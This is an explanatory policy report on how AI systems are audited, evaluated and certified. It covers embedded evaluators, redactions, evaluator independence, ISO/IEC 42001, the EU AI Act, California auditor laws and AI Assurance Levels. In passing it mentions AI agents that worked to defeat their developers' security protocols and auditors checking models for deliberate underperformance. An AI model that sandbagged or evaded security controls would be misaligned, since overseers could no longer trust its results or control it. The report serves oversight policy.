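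OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and request more access as they work. Transluce has promised to publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. If evaluators keep such promises, readers will at least know which questions went unanswered.

### What redaction does to a finding

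METR's first long study inside Anthropic shows how much a reader may have to take on trust. Over eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff conducted around fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and studied internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

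This analysis is independent, but it uses a company's data rather than independent measurements. Much of the estimate comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the pace of improvement had risen 1.9-fold (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, the increase was only 1.4-fold. To explain the difference, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. An outsider would need the scores behind the index to decide between these explanations.

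METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by warning that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions freely, and it lists the important kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

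Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions because the details are commercially sensitive and would show competitors how to go faster, increasing the risk METR is worried about. This is a plausible reason to withhold the causes of the acceleration, but it applies much less to the size of the acceleration, which METR was able to publish.

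The company's and the public's interests can coincide in this way, but outsiders can't tell when they do. Lilian Edwards, a professor of law who spoke to Krywko, expects decisions about redaction to be political and commercial. CNA reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, although a person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had become more open. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. A short delay is sensible if the finding would help attackers, but a delay with no deadline could keep a finding from the public until after the model's release.

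### Independence

In September 2026 more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It asks companies to use evaluators that they don't own or govern, that have no other significant business with them, and whose pay doesn't depend on their findings. It asks each company to embed several organisations and let them say where they disagree. The letter also asks for protection against retaliation, including lawsuits and the loss of funding after an unflattering report.

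It sets the standard for access at what a company's own senior staff would have for a comparable risk assessment, with exceptions for the data of customers and other third parties. It would allow redactions only for a limited time and only to protect specific interests, such as trade secrets and security. Some signatories run evaluation organisations and would benefit from such rules. Others, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, are academics.

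Even METR's arrangement with Anthropic falls short of these conditions, because the letter makes no exception for model architecture. Anthropic's choice of the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator conflicts with them more plainly. Tom's Guide points out that the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Accenture therefore has revenue to protect that is separate from its evaluation fee, and publishing a damaging report could harm a product it helps to sell.

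Anthropic will also pay Accenture directly for the evaluations. The letter doesn't forbid this, provided the fee doesn't depend on the findings. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that there is no settled system for funding such work and that Accenture's experience with businesses will inform its evaluations. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic considers pooled or government funding better. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that evaluators need independence, among other things, and should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially.

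Goodfire's independence from OpenAI is also open to question. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down. Close ties may be harmless or even useful when an evaluator mainly helps OpenAI's researchers fix problems, but they would be a serious weakness if the public were relying on the evaluator's verdict.

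METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing payment. It took none from Anthropic for its eleven-week study, although Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly for data analysis. But evaluators can have other reasons to be lenient with a company. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR would fail the standard for accountants, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that some of those employees have desks at the research centre where METR works. Embedding evaluators in a company could strengthen such ties. Chiodo expects auditors who join the Friday drinks to find it hard to criticise people who have become almost their friends. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke any authority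 it has.

METR's published conclusions are some evidence against these suspicions. METR agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low. But it also considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, a conclusion that an evaluator anxious to please its host would have had reason to leave out. The finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled is weaker evidence of independence, because Amodei was already warning about acceleration and McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

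A company's control over a report's text can be hard to see from outside. METR, which was also unpaid, tested Claude Opus 5.5 and sent its summary to Anthropic for review and editing before publication. METR approved the final wording and disclosed the arrangement, which is much better than leaving edits undisclosed, but readers still can't tell what the first draft contained.

### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid the auditor

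Experiments on AI evaluators would be hard to run because there are so few evaluators and developers. The best experimental evidence comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of an environmental audit reform at 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India.

Under the existing rules, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. These auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, mainly soot and dust, but independent measurements put the true share at 59%. Many of the auditors' false readings fell just below the limit.

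For about half the plants, chosen at random, the researchers changed the rules so that auditors were assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers repeated the measurements at some of these plants, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a limit. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules at the same time also reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the honesty of individual auditors can't explain the improvement. Plants under the new rules responded by polluting less.

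The experiment is strong evidence that auditors' incentives affect what they report, and that competent people with full access can still produce false reports. It doesn't show that paying auditors from a central fund would be enough, because the researchers changed several rules together. An AI evaluator that refuses payment from the developer has made only one of those changes. The developer still chooses the evaluator and can decline to invite it back. Losing access might hurt an organisation as much as losing a fee if its influence depends on seeing unreleased models.

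Differences in setting also make the Gujarat reform hard to copy. Soot in a chimney has a true concentration that a second engineer can measure, but no equivalent instrument exists for the risk from an unreleased model. Two honest evaluators may therefore disagree, and nobody can easily show which one was wrong, which would make it just as difficult to reward accuracy. Random assignment needs a supply of interchangeable auditors, while only a handful of organisations can investigate a frontier developer. And the plants knew that the state could punish them for pollution, whereas the evaluations at OpenAI and Anthropic are voluntary.

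Repeat measurement is the easiest of the reforms to borrow when a question has a definite answer. A second evaluator who hasn't seen the first one's results could rerun a random sample of its capability tests on the same model with the same settings. For more open-ended questions, two evaluators could study the same evidence and publish separate conclusions. METR and Apollo Research will both look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's models during training, so each could partly check the other's findings if OpenAI lets them examine the same records.

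## What do certificates and audits establish about a system?

The company that needs an invoice checker may find that one vendor advertises a certificate and another does not. The value of the certificate depends on what the certifier examined. The certifier may have measured how well one version of the software finds errors, compared the product with a set of legal requirements, or reviewed how the vendor manages its AI work. The vendor may also mention that its auditor holds an official credential, which is evidence about the auditor rather than the software.

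| What somebody attests | Example | What a buyer learns about capability |
|---|---|---|
| Measured performance of a model version | An auditor reruns the invoice test and confirms a score of 92% | How well that version did with that harness |
| A product's conformity with rules | A declaration of conformity under the EU AI Act | That somebody, often the vendor, judged its accuracy adequate for its stated purpose |
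| An organisation's management process | An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | That the vendor has procedures for testing, but not the results |
| An auditor's competence | Accreditation, or designation by a government | How far to trust the auditor's other statements |

Only performance measurements are direct evidence of capability. A management certificate is weak evidence, because it helps only to the extent that well-managed vendors build better software. Suppose 80% of vendors with good invoice checkers hold a management certificate, and so do 70% of vendors with poor ones. A buyer who started at even odds should then be only 53% confident that a certified vendor's product is good.

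A finding about performance also goes out of date soonest, because it applies only to the version the auditor tested. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Opus 5.5 in September, with three other Opus models in between, so by then an audit of Opus 4.6 was four releases behind.

Even an unchanged model can perform differently if the product around it changes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this configuration drift. A vendor might rewrite the model's instructions, give it a new tool, loosen a filter or send some requests to another model. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how large such effects can be.

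If each monthly update has a 5% chance of noticeably changing a product's accuracy, an audited accuracy figure has a 54% chance (0.95¹²) of still holding after a year. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions on which a finding depends and to withdraw it automatically when those conditions no longer hold. Auditors would review a company's governance once or twice a year and again after a major release or incident, and would automatically monitor whatever changes daily.

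An audit may also correctly clear a company's flagship model but miss a riskier system at the same company. Developers run many versions at once, including internal ones with more permissions than the public product.

### ISO/IEC 42001

The best-known AI certificate, based on ISO/IEC 42001, covers an organisation's "AI management system", meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures by which it governs the AI it develops or uses. Two international standards bodies published the standard in December 2023. It requires the organisation to adopt an AI policy, assess and treat its risks, consider how its systems could affect people and society, and conduct internal audits. An annex lists 38 controls on subjects such as data, documentation and the monitoring of systems in use. An organisation may leave out a control if it records a justification.

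One of these controls requires the organisation to define how it will check that its AI systems work. The standard doesn't prescribe a benchmark or a minimum score. A vendor whose invoice checker finds only 60% of errors could still earn the certificate if it had set that target, tested the product as planned and dealt with the problems it found.

Separate certification bodies issue the certificates, not the standards bodies. They audit an organisation in two stages, first its documents and readiness and then its practice. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit at least once a year. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025, over a year before it released Opus 4.6, so the certifier cannot have measured that model. A certificate may also cover only part of an organisation's business, which a buyer can check by reading its scope.

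A management certificate still has some use. A vendor that records complaints and tests each update will probably notice a fall in accuracy sooner than one that does neither. The buyer can also ask for the records that the standard requires the vendor to keep, which may well include the test results that the certificate omits.

### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies to products rather than management in general. Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must show that it meets requirements on risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 15, which covers accuracy, comes closest to addressing capability. It requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy for the system's purpose but doesn't set a figure. The provider must declare the system's accuracy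 level and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use.

Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, providers assess their own systems for most of the uses listed as high-risk, such as hiring, education and credit scoring, and no outsider has to run the system. Providers compare their quality management and technical documentation with the Act's requirements, sign a declaration of conformity and add the CE mark, which shows that a product may be sold in the EU.

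For biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, a provider may assess itself only if it has fully applied officially recognised technical standards or specifications. Otherwise it must use a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated for this work. AI in products that already need outside approval, including many medical devices, goes through that product's existing procedure, with the AI requirements added. The Act has no conformity assessment for general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra, although developers of the most powerful ones must evaluate them.

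A notified body's certificate can last up to four years for a listed use and five for a regulated product. A provider needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but if a system keeps learning after its sale, changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment don't count as substantial modifications. The system's accuracy may therefore change without affecting its legal status.

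Most providers of listed systems must also enter them in a public EU database, along with the declaration and the instructions for use. The accuracy figure in those instructions may be more useful to a buyer than the CE mark, because it is a specific claim that the buyer can test. The technical documentation supporting that figure usually stays private.

None of this is compulsory yet for high-risk systems. The duties were to start in August 2026 for listed uses and in August 2027 for regulated products. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A vendor that claims conformity before the duties apply may have done all the required work, but it doesn't yet face the Act's penalties if the claim is wrong.

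### California's registered and designated auditors

In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws that regulate AI auditors. Neither requires a developer to hire one.

AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" AI audit without registering, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors have to list the laws under which they work and any accreditations they hold, describe their services and submit a standard operating procedure, but they don't have to pass an examination. A covered audit assesses the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, so an auditor could complete one without measuring how well any model performs.

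The auditor gives the company a signed report of the results, any deficiencies, and any evidence the auditor could not obtain. The law doesn't require the auditor or the company to publish the report. The state publishes details of the auditor, next to a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

Registered auditors may accept reasonable pay from the companies they audit, but they may not assess systems or controls that they helped design. They also may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the company for the subject of the audit. An earlier draft of the law would have stopped auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, so they can start negotiating the day after it ends.

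SB 813 adds a higher tier of auditor, the independent verification organisation. The office of Senator McNerney, who wrote the law, describes the scheme as voluntary. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria. Applicants must show technical expertise and independence from the companies they assess, and propose the benchmarks and methods they would use. They may charge market rates, but no payment may depend on the result.

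This tier is closer to a measure of capability than the registry is, because these organisations must know how to assess the risks of an AI system in operation. But the law prescribes no tests or pass mark, so two designated organisations could judge the same model differently. Each must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods, governance and funding, but it does not have to publish its conclusions about any system.

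State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed on 18 September, refers to AI agents that had worked to defeat their developers' security protocols. The order made some of the deadlines in both laws about a year earlier, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). It also convened four experts to recommend stronger rules.

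They reported on 18 November. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) says they want the state to set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that they recommend that California license auditors, be able to revoke a licence for a lack of independence or expertise, and consider assigning auditors itself instead of letting developers hire them. Legislators cannot introduce bills based on these recommendations until December.

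### Illinois and the White House accord

Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, which goes further than California's current laws. A yearly audit is better suited to checking a company's governance than its models, because a developer working at Anthropic's 2026 pace would release several new models between audits.

The federal government has relied on a voluntary accord on "super intelligence", which President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. The Western Journal, a conservative outlet, quotes it most fully in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Companies agree to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have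 an internal team check the controls, and work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator". An independent committee of the board receives the reports.

The external auditor judges whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. This could include checking how the company measures capability, but the accord does not require the auditor to measure capability. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method. None of the four commitments requires a company to publish the findings.

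| Scheme | Who may audit | What they check | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1405 | Auditors that register and follow its independence rules | Controls and processes needed to comply with state law | Details of the auditor |
| SB 813 | Organisations that the state designates for their expertise | Risks of AI systems, by methods the organisation proposes | The state's criteria for designation |
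| White House accord | Any "independent" auditor or evaluator | Whether a company's controls and monitoring work | Nothing, unless the company chooses |

A buyer could therefore learn that a registered auditor had examined a developer, or that the developer had kept its promise to the White House, without seeing any test results.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Audits also differ in how thoroughly the auditor can check a claim. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe these differences. Brundage's co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the testing company UL Solutions, organisations that could gain work or influence if such audits became common.

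| Level | Time and access | What the auditor may conclude | What the auditor may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, with several model versions and a little internal information | Standard tests revealed no dangerous capability | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, undisclosed models, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months, with partial access to models' internals, company documents, computing records and staff | The company's own test results hold up, and it followed its release rules | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
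| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access to all models and authority to examine anything | No major training run went undisclosed | Tampering with the monitoring itself, or collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with several independent teams, checks on the hardware and unannounced inspections | The company kept to agreed limits even if it tried to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody had foreseen |

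The assurance level describes how confident the auditor is in the conclusion, not how good the system is. An auditor could conclude at AAL-3 that a company's safeguards are very poor. A vendor that advertised "AAL-3" without the conclusion would tell buyers only that an auditor had examined the system closely.

Moving from AAL-1 to AAL-2 adds the most evidence about capability. An AAL-1 auditor might report that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that a model could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. Like any failure on a test, this proves little without good elicitation. At AAL-2, the auditor can remove all the model's safeguards and examine its internals for signs of deliberate underperformance. The auditor also reruns some of the company's own evaluations, which could reveal that the company published only its best results. Finally, the auditor checks statistically that the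 audited model is the one customers receive. This check would have mattered for Llama 4 Maverick and o3, whose best-known scores came from versions that were never released to the public.

AAL-3 and AAL-4 deal mainly with the possibility that the company is lying. A buyer of invoice software hardly needs that much assurance, because it can test the product on its own invoices. Brundage and colleagues have in mind cases such as an agreement between the United States and China, where neither side would accept the other's word.

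In January 2026, they judged the best existing practice to be at AAL-1 and recommended that level as the minimum for developers of advanced AI. They set AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, and thought it achievable by mid-2026 if companies invested in protecting their secrets and auditors standardised their methods. They considered AAL-3 very difficult at the time, and AAL-4 infeasible. The embedded evaluations that OpenAI and Anthropic have since agreed to resemble AAL-2 in their access to staff and, in some cases, their length, but none lets the evaluator examine whatever it chooses, as AAL-3 would.

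The cost also rises steeply. Brundage and colleagues estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit costs between $300,000 and $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year.

### How the market for certificates can fail

The company being certified usually pays the certifier and can hire a different one next time. Even an evaluator that takes no money may depend on the company for access. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI developers, according to CalMatters. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all*, state legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators have told her they need to be careful because they want companies to let them back in.

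The same report quotes Caroline Siegel-Singh, of the Federation of American Scientists, who compares AI audits with bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could in effect shop for the rating they wanted. She suggests that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common pool.

Vendors who shop around for a certifier can mislead buyers even if every certifier is honest, just as they can by publishing only the best of several test results. Suppose each of five certifiers passes 90% of good products and 10% of bad ones, with independent errors. If vendors can try all five and mention only a pass, 41% of bad products get a certificate. A buyer who initially thought a product was equally likely to be good or bad should then be 71% confident that a certified one is good, instead of 90% if there were only one certifier. Vendors could restore much of the lost information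 by disclosing every audit they started, including those that ended without a certificate. Having the state assign the auditor, as California's experts suggest, would remove the choice.

A simple pass mark also hides differences between products that pass. If the limit is an error rate of 5%, one invoice checker may make 1,000 mistakes in 100,000 invoices and another 4,900, and both vendors can display the same certificate.

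Certifiers may have a financial reason to issue a plain pass instead of exact grades. For example, three products might be worth 1, 2 and 3 to buyers who can't tell them apart, and a certifier might charge every client the same fee. If it issues a plain pass to the two better products, buyers will pay 2.5 for either and 1 for the uncertified one. Each certified vendor gains 1.5, so the certifier can charge each of them 1.5 and earn 3. If it publishes exact grades, the middle product sells for only 2, so its vendor will pay at most 1 for the certificate. Charging both vendors 1 earns the certifier 2. The vendor of the best product would prefer exact grades, since it would keep 2 after the fee instead of 1, and therefore has a reason to publish its test results alongside the certificate.

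A high audit fee can make a certificate a sign of the vendor's size instead of its product's quality. A vendor with annual sales of $100 million can spend $300,000 on an audit, while one with sales of $1 million cannot, however good its product. In Spence's model, education separates productive workers from less productive ones because productive workers can get it more easily. Similarly, a certificate separates good products from bad ones only if the good ones are cheaper to certify, for example because they need fewer repairs before they pass.

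Making audits compulsory would not solve all of this. Matt O'Shaughnessy, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, told CalMatters that organisations are more likely to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to meet a legal requirement.

### Liability, repeat business and accreditation

Certification can work despite these incentives if a worthless certificate costs somebody money, for example through a lawsuit. An early version of SB 813 would have protected developers from civil claims for harm caused by an AI model that a state-approved private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Since any of these certificates would have given the same protection, the most lenient would have been the most attractive.

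Under the final law, an audit performed to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. A court can ask what the auditor examined and whether the developer acted on the findings, so a careful audit helps a developer more than a careless one. Mondaq concludes that an audit can help reduce liability, but if the developer ignored a defect in the auditor's report, the audit might help the other side.

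Certifiers also want to stay in business. Suppose a certifier has 100 clients, each worth $30,000 a year in profit, and would lose 20 of them if it applied its standard strictly. Leniency is then worth $600,000 a year. If being exposed as lenient would destroy the certifier's $10 million business, leniency pays only when the chance of exposure is below 6% a year.

The chance that a certifier will be exposed for a false certificate depends on what the certificate attests. A buyer can discover within months that software certified as 95% accurate is right only 80% of the time. A certificate for a company's management procedures is hard to prove wrong this way, because a company with sound procedures can still sell a poor product. Fear of exposure therefore does more to keep certifiers honest about performance than about management.

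Accreditation can raise the chance that a lenient certifier is caught. An accreditation body checks that a certifier is competent and impartial, reviews its work, and can withdraw its recognition. If the body caught the lenient certifier one year in ten, the certifier's expected loss would be $1 million a year, more than it earns by being lenient. For ISO/IEC 42001, accreditation bodies can use a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, which sets out the competence that certifiers of AI management systems need.

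Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the White House accord needs this kind of discipline because it does not define who may conduct an assessment or what independence requires. Her company, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain customers from stricter rules. Her objection is still sound, because two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. She also wants assessors to disclose their business ties to the developer and what they left out, and warns that smaller developers need standards they can afford.

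Accreditation for one kind of audit does not show competence in another. Someone who is good at reviewing governance may not know how to elicit a model's hacking ability, and Desai accepts that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every aspect of an AI system. She praises a new service that tries to combine both kinds of expertise by pairing SOC 2, an established examination of a company's security and other controls, with AIUC-1, a certificate that involves quarterly technical tests of AI agents. The organisations offering the service, the accountants' body AICPA and the company AIUC, have a commercial interest in its success, but quarterly tests suit fast-changing agents better than a certificate that lasts three years.

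Auditors of the most advanced models also need oversight. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit body like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. The new body would hold AI auditors to standards approved by the government and could revoke their accreditation.
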